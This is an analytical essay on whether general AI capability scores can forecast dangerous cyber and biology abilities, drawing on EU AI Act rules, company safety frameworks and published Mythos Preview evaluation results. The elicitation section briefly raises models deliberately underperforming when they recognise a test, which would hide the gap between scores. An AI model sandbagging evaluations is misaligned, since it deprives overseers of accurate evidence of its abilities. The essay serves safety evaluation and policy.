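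For a realist, the slope ratio is a measurement only if someone can defend the scale. One defense would be evidence that capability is a quantity, perhaps from tests like the one with three models and three benchmarks. Another would be a law that holds across model families and connects capability to something researchers can measure independently, such as training compute. Without either, a realist should not say that progress doubled in speed or that its speed stayed the same.

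A realist can still say a good deal using only dates and the order of models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview, and Opus 5, released before September, scored above it. By this measure, Mythos Preview was less than five months ahead of the Opus line. The margins of error still apply, but rescaling the scores would not change that figure as long as the order of the models stayed the same.

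## What each reading allows us to say about untested dangerous abilities

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually has its scores on dozens of general benchmarks but far fewer results on dangerous abilities, such as building cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Tests of those abilities are slow and need specialists. Developers and regulators therefore use general capability to help decide which models need closer testing.

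How far they can rely on it depends on why the result is missing. The table separates five judgements that are easy to confuse.

| What someone has to judge | What an instrumentalist can claim | What a realist can claim | Further premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a model would do on an existing test that nobody has run on it | A probability, from other models' results | The same probability, with a reason for it | The model resembles those already tested |
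| Whether a model is safe because a more capable one passed its assessment | Weaker models have seldom beaten stronger ones on this ability | A model with less of the trait has less of whatever depends on it | The weaker model has no special strength in this ability |
| What a model stronger than any tested so far can do | A forecast from the existing trend | The same cause should go on having the same effect | The relationship keeps its shape at higher scores |
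| Whether a model has an ability for which no test exists | Nothing specific | A rough expectation | The ability depends on the trait |
| Whether a model has an ability it has not shown | How much earlier models improved when testers tried harder | The ability may exist despite the low score | Testers know what a determined user could get from the model |

### Forecasting a test that exists

Suppose many models have scores on both a general index and a test of one dangerous ability, each standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Experts decide that danger starts at 1.5 on the test. If the test scores follow a normal distribution, about 7% of the models are above that threshold.

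If the index and the test have a correlation of *r*, models at *x* on the index average *r* × *x* on the test, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²) around that average. With a correlation of 0.9, models at +1 on the index average 0.9 on the test, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The danger line is 0.6 above that average, or 1.38 standard deviations, and about 8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The table gives the chance of passing the danger line in other cases.

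| Model's index score | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.03% |
| +1 | 12% | 8% |
| +2 | 28% | 75% |

The stronger correlation makes little difference to the estimate for a model at +1. It matters much more for an average model, which would then almost certainly lack the dangerous ability, and for a model at +2, which would then probably have it.

An instrumentalist can state these probabilities if the new model comes from the same population as the models used to measure the correlation. A realist starts from the same figures, but if they can also show that the trait causes the test scores, they have some reason to expect the correlation to hold for a model with a new design. An instrumentalist would want to see results for that design first.

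The correlation is itself an estimate, and dangerous-capability tests often have results for only a few models. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.17 to 0.73. For a model at +2, the 28% could then be anywhere from 12% to 48%.

Microsoft uses general scores to decide which models get dangerous-capability tests. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff run benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, during training and again before release. Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment of abilities such as offensive cyber operations and weapons development. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early signal currently available, but intends to replace them with more direct tests as those tests improve.

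A poor forecast does little harm for models that go on to the deeper assessment, because the direct tests will correct it. The other models don't get those tests, so Microsoft relies on their low general scores as evidence that the danger is absent or small.

### One ability can rise alone

Neither reading supports that inference without a further premise, because training can raise one ability without changing the others. For example, a model might score +1 on an index that has a correlation of 0.9 with the dangerous test. If someone trains the model on attack code until its score on that test is one standard deviation higher than it would otherwise have been, its chance of passing the danger line rises from 8% to 82%. Its index score stays the same if none of the index's benchmarks covers attack code.

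An instrumentalist would say that this model no longer belongs to the population in which the correlation held. A realist would say that the index still measures the trait correctly, but that this ability now also depends on something else. Epoch AI's warning about highly specialised models applies here too.

Microsoft's rules deal with part of this problem. Staff repeat the general benchmarks when they fine-tune a model with more than a third of the computation that went into the original, though training on a single subject usually takes far less. They also repeat them at least every six months for models covered by the framework. But general benchmarks may not reveal a narrow improvement, and Microsoft excludes "application-oriented" benchmarks, such as financial market prediction, from this screening. The screening would probably detect a model that had become a much better programmer,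 but it could miss one that had learned only a particular set of laboratory procedures.

A model that has already had a deeper assessment gets another if fine-tuning might have affected a dangerous ability. This safeguard is better because it depends on what people trained the model to do rather than on its general score.

### Clearing a model by comparison

Developers often release a large model together with smaller, cheaper ones. Assessing each from scratch would repeat much of the work, so a developer might assess the largest and argue that the others are no more dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such comparisons "relative capability assessments".

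The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, has a rule for such comparisons. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the rule using Anthropic's models. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and gives the smaller Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on its Opus work for Sonnet too.

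The full conditions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one particular risk, if:

- it foresees no "materially different" way for the model to cause the harm;
- the model's scores on light-weight benchmarks of both general capability and the specific risk are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error;
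- there are "no known differences" in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The company must also allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

A lower general score would not by itself show that a new model is worse at an untested dangerous task. Suppose the new model scores half a standard deviation below the reference model on the index, and the two models are otherwise unrelated. The new model still has a 23% chance of being better at the task if the correlation between the index and the task is 0.9, and a 42% chance if it is 0.5. Only a realist who thought that the general trait alone determined the dangerous ability could rule out that possibility, and most realists accept that models also have narrower strengths.

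The benchmark for the specific risk improves the prediction a great deal. Suppose the dangerous ability correlates 0.5 with the index and 0.8 with a lightweight benchmark for that risk, and the index and the benchmark correlate 0.5. Judged by the index alone, a model that scores +1 has a 12% chance of passing the danger line. If it also scores 0 on the benchmark, the chance falls to 1%, and if it scores +1.5, the chance rises to 33%.

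Shared training also makes a tested model a better guide to an untested one. Suppose the reference model is at +1 on the index and scores 0.5 on the dangerous test, as a correlation of 0.5 predicts. For an unrelated model at +1, this result leaves the chance of danger at 12%. But if the two models have similar training data, their scores will probably depart from the forecast in similar ways. If those departures correlate 0.8, the chance falls to about 3%. The comparison between Opus and Sonnet is therefore much safer than one between models from different companies.

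The Code's conditions supply most of the premises the inference needs, but they require only "no known differences", and a company that has not looked for a narrow strength will not know of one. The reference model may also not have completed the Code's full assessment. It can qualify without doing so if it was on the market before the Code came out in 2025 and the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

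The rule mostly affects outside testing. A company that meets the conditions does not have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside researchers the access that the Code otherwise requires after release. The exemption does not cover the company's own evaluations. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

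A second, more loosely worded exemption in the Code lets companies skip its security rules for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing such a model. This holds if the model is worse at everything dangerous, but not if it only has a lower average. Suppose four dangerous abilities each correlate 0.9 with the index, and their departures from the forecast are independent. A model half a standard deviation below the downloadable one on the index would then have about a 65% chance of beating it on at least one of the four.

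Anthropic uses general capability to decide when a new model needs its own published risk analysis. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for one when Anthropic releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed. The next regular report, due every three to six months, covers other released models and may group similar ones together. A model with one new dangerous ability but an ordinary general score could therefore be in use for months before Anthropic publishes an analysis of its risks, unless Anthropic counted that ability as making the model significantly more capable.

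### Models stronger than any yet tested

If a model is clearly stronger than every model already assessed, comparing it with a reference model cannot show that it lacks a dangerous ability. To forecast that ability, we have to extrapolate the relationship between the index and the ability beyond the existing data.

Suppose all the tested models are at +1 or below on the index, the correlation is 0.9, and the next model is at +2. Three assumptions fit the existing scores equally well:

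| What happens above +1 | Expected test score at +2 | Chance of passing the danger line |
|---|---|---|
| The ability rises half as fast as before | 1.35 | 37% |
| It rises at the same rate | 1.80 | 75% |
| It rises twice as fast | 2.70 | Over 99% |

An instrumentalist can choose between these assumptions by checking how earlier forecasts turned out. Ruan and colleagues successfully forecast the performance of strong models from weak ones, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a new dangerous ability will follow the same kind of curve. A realist can argue that the trait should keep having the same effect, but causes often have limits. Fertiliser is a real cause of growth, yet adding more helps a crop only up to a point. Both sides must assume that the relationship keeps its shape.

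The Code does let companies disregard "minor increases in capabilities" over the reference model if those increases do not materially increase the risk. Its wording suggests that a model cleared by this comparison can't become the next reference, because a reference model needs a full assessment unless it predates the Code, and the cleared model has skipped part of one. If it could, ten successive increases of a tenth of a standard deviation would add up to a large one.

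Elsewhere, the Code requires companies to extrapolate for planning. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Even a forecast with a wide margin of error is useful for planning, because a company can prepare safeguards for the early end of the range.

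### The AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Act uses training computation as a stand-in for general capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It then counts as a model with "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

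Predicting a dangerous ability from computation takes two forecasts, one from computation to general capability and another from general capability to the dangerous ability. Suppose computation correlates 0.7 with the index, the index correlates 0.5 with the dangerous ability, and computation affects the dangerous ability only through general capability. The correlation between computation and the dangerous ability is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A model two standard deviations above average in computation would have about a 20% chance of passing the danger line, compared with 28% for a model equally far above average on the index.

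The advantage of computation over benchmarks is that developers know how much computation a model will use before they have a model to test. According to *Recital 112*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold.

The explanatory note on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". An instrumentalist could accept the second phrase as it stands. The first sounds more realist, since it implies that there is something to approximate, but the rule works the same way on either reading.

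The threshold has become a worse guide to which models are at the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and the Commission had not committed to an update.

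The Act treats high computation as a reason for scrutiny, but a model below the threshold can still count as posing systemic risk. This happens if benchmarks or other suitable methods show that it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model on grounds such as its autonomy, the tools it can use or its number of users.

### Abilities for which no test exists

An instrumentalist cannot forecast a dangerous ability when no test of it exists, because nobody can calculate its correlation with the index. If the correlation could be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that a model at +2 is dangerous could be anything from 7% to nearly 100%. Even that range assumes a danger threshold of 1.5, and without a test there is no scale on which to set a threshold.

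They might try to estimate one from other tests, since most benchmarks correlate strongly with an index when they first appear. But this assumes that the ability is typical of those that people already test. Researchers tend to build tests for abilities they can score cheaply and automatically, so an ability that still has no test may well be unusual, like the picture puzzles that hardly correlated with the average of standard benchmarks.

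A realist can do better, but only by showing that the ability depends on the trait. Suppose the trait is reliability at each step of a task, and experts agree that a certain attack needs 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its attempts, and one that is right 99% of the time would succeed in about 61%. These forecasts for an untested task rely on knowledge of the task and the model's reliability, not on correlations among other benchmarks.

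The forecasts are only as reliable as that knowledge. If failed attempts had no consequences, an attacker with the weaker model could make 1,000 independent attempts, with about a 99% chance that at least one would succeed. A person who corrected the model's mistakes along the way would need far fewer attempts. If someone found a shorter way to carry out the attack, the calculation would no longer apply.

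Microsoft makes a claim of this kind when it describes its six general abilities as "precursors" to dangerous ones. A precursor is something the dangerous ability needs, whereas a leading indicator only has to give early warning. Microsoft also asks experts to identify technical bottlenecks in each threat, the steps an attacker would find hardest, and uses them to rule out some scenarios early. If a scenario can't work without the bottleneck step, and the model reliably fails at that step however people prompt it, this is much better evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability than a low average score is.

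The Code requires companies to carry out "open-ended testing" alongside fixed tests, to look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what a model can do. Testers may find a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to write a benchmark for. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how much the testers missed.

### Abilities that a model has not shown

A test score depends on the model and on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out its best performance. A model that fails a hacking task with one attempt and no tools might succeed with a command line and a hundred attempts.

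Suppose researchers accurately estimated the correlation of 0.9 from tests run without full elicitation, and full elicitation would raise every model's score on the dangerous test by 0.5. A model at +1 on the index would then have an expected score of 1.4 under full elicitation, not 0.9, and its chance of passing the danger line would be 41%, not 8%.

An instrumentalist can correct for this with records of how much earlier models gained from extra effort. A realist can add that the ability was there before anyone brought it out, much as in Harding and Sharadin's account of what a model would do if it tried. The realist must then show that the testers revealed the ability rather than taught it, which is hard if they trained the model on similar tasks. The distinction often doesn't matter for safety, because the danger is the same either way if criminals could do the same training.

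General scores can help to detect weak elicitation. With a correlation of 0.9, a model at +2 on the index should score about 1.8 on the dangerous test, and only about 3 such models in 1,000 would score below 0.6. Testers should check for refusals, broken tools or a badly worded prompt before they accept a result that low. Models may also underperform deliberately when they recognise a test, which could lower both scores together, so that comparing them would not reveal the problem.

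The Code requires testers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing, and to reproduce the tools that ordinary users will have. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, their safety margin must allow for under-elicitation and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This last requirement fits the instrumentalist reading because it has companies judge a method by its record.

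Elicitation also affects comparisons between models. If testers spent a month on the reference model and a day on the new one, the new model will look weaker than it is. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that developers lack standard elicitation methods for hacking challenges, which makes their results hard to compare. It also suggests using computation to pick out models for attention, then comparing each with a reference model on general capability relevant to the risk. For that comparison, testers need to put equal effort into eliciting both models' abilities.

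Testers also have to decide when to stop trying to get a model to do something. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that such decisions shape a model's safety profile, yet developers do not have to disclose them as decisions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over biological tests, and that their methods and baselines differ. A regulator who reads that a model "could not" do something may therefore be unable to tell how hard the testers tried to get it to do so.

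### When a weak forecast is enough

A forecast that is too weak to show that a model is safe can still be a good reason to test it. Suppose that missing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as a test costs, and that a test would always catch the danger in time. Testing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%, so an index can justify skipping the test only if it puts the chance below 1%. If an index correlates only 0.5 with the ability, a model that scores +1 on it has a 12% chance of being dangerous, which is easily enough to justify a test.

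| Harm of missing a dangerous model, relative to the cost of a test | Models that could skip the test, correlation of 0.5 | Models that could skip the test, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 15% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 1% | 57% |

With the weaker correlation and the greater harm, almost every model needs the test, so the index is of little use. A good index can make the test unnecessary for more than half of them, although even these figures assume that no model has had narrow training. The Code includes a precautionary principle for risks where the "lack or quality of scientific data" prevents a complete assessment, and an unknown correlation is a clear case of missing data.

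The reply is that tests take time and people that developers could spend on more dangerous models. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and describes the staff who run them as having a relevant doctorate, a published test or three years' experience. It names four risks that companies must address for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that tested ten small models separately for each risk would need 40 evaluations. The Code therefore says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and that companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

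The answer changes if tests cost more relative to the harm of missing a dangerous model. If that harm were only ten times the cost of a test, testing would be worthwhile above a 10% chance of danger. A model at +1 would then need a test if the correlation were 0.5, which gives a 12% chance of danger, but not if it were 0.9, which gives 8%. Few people would put the harm of a biological attack that low, but the ratio might be reasonable for a minor risk or a model with very few users.

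The reply is weakest when the test is cheap. A short benchmark for the specific risk costs far less than a month of expert work, and in the earlier example its result could change the chance that a model is dangerous from 12% to either 1% or 33%. A developer who can't afford a full evaluation of every model can usually afford to run the benchmark on all of them, then reserve the experts for the models that score high.

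## What tests of cyber and biological abilities show

By late 2026, Anthropic and outside testers had published enough results on cyberattacks and biology to check whether the general capability of particular models would have predicted a dangerous ability before anyone tested for it. The answer differs between the two subjects and between tasks within each.

### Exploits that nobody trained for

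Attacking software usually requires finding a flaw and then building an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not allow. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had made a leap in both skills. Largely for this reason, Anthropic gave the model only to partners who would use it to secure important software.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have its cybersecurity skills. They attribute these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

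This account fits the realist reading, because raising a general trait should also raise abilities that nobody aimed at. But it describes how Anthropic trained the model and isn't an experiment. Thomson's theory, which has thousands of skills and no general trait, predicts the same improvement, because writing software exercises many of the small skills that attacks need.

Could anyone have forecast the jump from general capability? Suppose a model scores 1% on an exploit test, and its successor is 8 ECI points more capable. That is roughly the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, counting the 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend and about two months of normal progress. By the ECI formula, the successor's expected score depends heavily on the test's slope:

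| Slope of the exploit test | Expected score of the successor |
|---|---|
| 0.08, as for WeirdML | 2% |
| 0.21, as for ARC-AGI | 5% |
| 0.50 | 36% |
| 0.70 | 73% |

When every earlier model scores close to zero, the slope is almost impossible to estimate from their scores. A reasonable forecast in March 2026 would have had to cover nearly this whole range. Anthropic could have inferred from general capability that a jump was possible, which is a good reason to run the test, but not that it would happen.

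Tests that give credit for partial progress make forecasting easier. ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, divides exploitation into 16 steps. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that all the models tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress on the harder steps. Mythos Preview gained full control for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any of them with the standard tools. Measured only by full control, this would have looked like a sudden leap, but the intermediate steps showed that Opus 4.6 had already made some progress. ExploitBench came out after Mythos Preview, however, so nobody could have used it for a forecast in March.

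The size of the leap also depends on what people count. Anthropic turned the Firefox experiment into a formal test with 250 trials and found that almost every success used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. Much of the higher success rate therefore came from recognising the best flaws and exploiting them reliably.

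### Seven months ahead, or five

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure the jump. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into an index called the Cyber-ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

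Some commentators had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at cyberattacks. Epoch AI traces part of the disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

This 7-month lead compares with Mythos Preview's lead of about 5 months on Anthropic's general index. If cyber scores depended only on general capability, and both trends came from the same models, the two leads would be equal. A model 5 months ahead in general capability would match the level expected of a model released 5 months later, so it would also match that model's expected cyber score, whatever the shape of the curve relating cyber scores to general capability.

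Five months is within the interval of 3 to 13, but so is a lead more than twice as long, so the agreement is a weak test. The two trends also use different benchmarks and different models. Anthropic's includes only its own models, whereas Epoch AI's cyber data include models from several developers. If Anthropic's trend had been running 2 months behind the industry's, a model 5 months ahead of Anthropic's trend would be only 3 months ahead of the industry's.

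Even a much closer match wouldn't show that one factor was responsible, since a larger or longer-trained model could improve at many separate abilities and be 5 months ahead on all of them. A clear mismatch wouldn't refute a general factor either, because cyberattack could be a narrower skill that exists alongside it.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the Cyber-ECI now uses 34 cyber benchmarks that are not in the general ECI. To score a model, Epoch AI holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates the model's capability from its cyber results alone. A model with a general ECI of 150 and a Cyber-ECI of 155 does as well on cyber tests as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 155. Because Epoch AI scales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, the index can reveal a sudden jump by one model, but it can't show whether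 cyber ability has been growing faster than general capability for years.

Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview could have provided a better test, but Epoch AI has no general ECI for the early version. Both came from the same training process, and the later one was much better at exploits. A matching rise in its general score would have favoured a shared cause, while little general gain would have pointed to a narrower one.

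### Finding flaws and using them

"Cyber ability" may itself be too broad to forecast as one thing. Anthropic tested three of its models on several kinds of cyber task without their safeguards:

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Finding an unspecified flaw that causes at least a crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
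| Building a working exploit for Firefox | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

From Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview, the odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.4 on the first test and 25 on the third. The ECI formula can fit both increases only if the third test's slope is about ten times the first's. Part of the difference comes from a ceiling on the first test, which Epoch AI suspects is essentially saturated. If faulty tasks capped scores there at 85%, the odds would have risen nearly fourfold. The gain in reproducing flaws would still be much smaller than the gain in exploiting them.

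Evidence from real software is also weaker for finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with both Mythos Preview's arrival and a surge in spending. Anthropic's programme offered partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if run as intensively.

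One case suggests that they might have. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. Curl may be unrepresentative, because its maintainers had already fixed flaws that the earlier tools found. But a model far better at finding flaws should have found some that those tools had missed.

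Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter. The two skills improved at very different rates, but building exploits helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

### Similar general scores, different cyber skills

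Models with similar general capability can differ greatly in cyber ability, partly because developers can change one without the other. Anthropic highlighted gains in coding when it released Claude Opus 4.7, but Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that it had also tried to lower the model's cyber capabilities. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* rates the model above Opus 4.6 in general but equal to it on cyber tasks.

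A forecast of Opus 4.7's cyber results based on its general score would probably have been too high, because Anthropic had deliberately weakened the link between the two. The flat cyber scores don't show whether Anthropic removed the ability or made the model less inclined to use it. If the model is only less inclined to use it, a determined user might be able to undo the change.

A later pair of models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows the separation more clearly. They had almost the same score on Anthropic's general index, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its comparison, including exploit-building. A regulator who cleared Mythos 5.1 because Opus 5 was equally capable and had passed would have missed a large difference in cyber ability.

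If Anthropic had reduced Opus 5's cyber skills, as it tried to do with Opus 4.7, that could explain part of the gap. An outsider who saw only the two general scores could not have known.

### Dangerous knowledge in biology

Language models' knowledge of dangerous biology used to follow their general capability closely. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into one general capability score and checked how closely a range of safety tests followed it. Scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity had a strong positive correlation with the general score, so at the time someone could have forecast a model's hazardous-knowledge score fairly well from its general score.

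This is less impressive than it sounds, because the hazardous-knowledge test had the same format as many of the ordinary benchmarks and drew on the same scientific background. It is easier to use exam scores to predict other exam scores than to predict performance on a long practical task.

Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that the pattern has weakened among the strongest models. The table combines scores from Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

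| Biology test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions that include images | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| First long virology task | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Experts average 0.22 on the virology questions, and all three models score far above that. Mythos Preview's jump in general capability brought only modest gains on these tests, but a large gain in exploits. Anthropic judged the model's biological risk profile effectively similar to that of earlier models, but restricted its release because of its cyber skills.

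A one-factor model can allow for this by giving exploit tests steeper slopes than biology tests. It fits less well when scores fall as general capability rises. Mythos Preview scored lower than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a test involving the safety screening of DNA orders. That test covers only ten cases, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Mythos 5 also scored slightly below Mythos Preview on all three tests in the table, although its general score was higher (161.3 against 158.9). The intervals around those two scores overlap, so the models may not differ in general capability. Anthropic doesn't think the weaker results on the long tasks reflect a loss of ability. It found that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers than Opus 4.7 and often left out small steps that earned marks.

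However, experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5 described it as the strongest model they had evaluated, and an outside panel rated it above Mythos Preview. If the experts are right, the automated tests missed an improvement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 might significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, but that it could not yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. It said the conclusion about new weapons was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

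Part of the evidence for concern came from a defensive exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the six biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

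That is weak evidence because there were only six teams. If only luck decided the order, non-specialists would take the top two places 20% of the time. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how far behind the non-specialists would have been without it.

### From a test score to real harm

Even a perfect forecast of a model's test score would not show whether the model will cause harm. Testers can run the test instead of forecasting its result, but more tests of the same kind would not settle that question, because harm depends on how people use the model in the world.

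Anthropic measured part of this in a trial in which biologists planned a difficult laboratory procedure in writing. Experts listed 18 mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. Biologists using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of them, and those using Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Nobody produced a complete plan, and Anthropic notes that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

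This trial is better evidence about harm than any written test, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. If the novices were split evenly and about half of each group succeeded at some task, a difference of up to about 16 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. The trial also tested models about a year older than Mythos 5, and a null result for one generation may not hold for the next. It does show that people can't infer how much a model helps in practice from its knowledge of biology alone.

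The second gap still exists in cybersecurity, but it is narrower because a model can act on software directly and testers can try it on real programs. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

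The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. For the Mythos 5 assessment, the institute ran a later simulation with some basic defences. No model completed all 23 steps, and the furthest any model got was step 21.

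### Explaining a jump only afterwards

No test result can count against realists if they accept a general cause wherever scores rise together and a special one wherever they don't. After the April results, people could easily credit general capability for the leap in exploits, but if the scores had stayed near zero, they could just as easily have said that exploits needed a special skill. They can explain the smaller gains in biology by a missing special skill too, pointing to Mythos Preview's poor judgement about which plans would work.

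Realists can fairly use both kinds of explanation if they have independent evidence for the special cause. They have it for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic said it had tried to reduce the model's cyber skills. Anthropic's explanation of Mythos 5's scores on the long virology tasks is also testable, since testers could ask for fuller answers and see whether the scores recover. Without such evidence for Opus 5, saying that it must have had less of some cyber-specific skill than Mythos 5.1 only restates the result.

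The cases still offer realists some support. If Carlini and colleagues are right about the training, Mythos Preview gained an ability that nobody had tried to give it, and a realist has a reason to expect more such surprises. An instrumentalist can expect them too, but only because they have happened before. However, the realist also has to explain why the same general improvement helped so much with exploits and so little with several biology tests.

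Instrumentalists don't need to give that explanation. They can use a general index for hazardous-knowledge tests, where it had a good record in 2024, and a narrower one for exploits. But their forecasts were weakest where people most needed them, on a test that every earlier model had failed. They too risk relying on hindsight, because with a general index, a cyber index and dozens of separate benchmarks to choose from, someone can nearly always find one that would have predicted the latest jump.

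Mythos 5 had a slightly higher general score, so someone who believed in a single general factor could have predicted in advance that its cyber and biology scores would stay level or rise a little. Its success rate at building Firefox exploits rose by nearly 18 percentage points, its biology scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04, and it failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether these results fit the prediction depends on how large a rise or fall the believer would have allowed, and nobody had published a figure beforehand.
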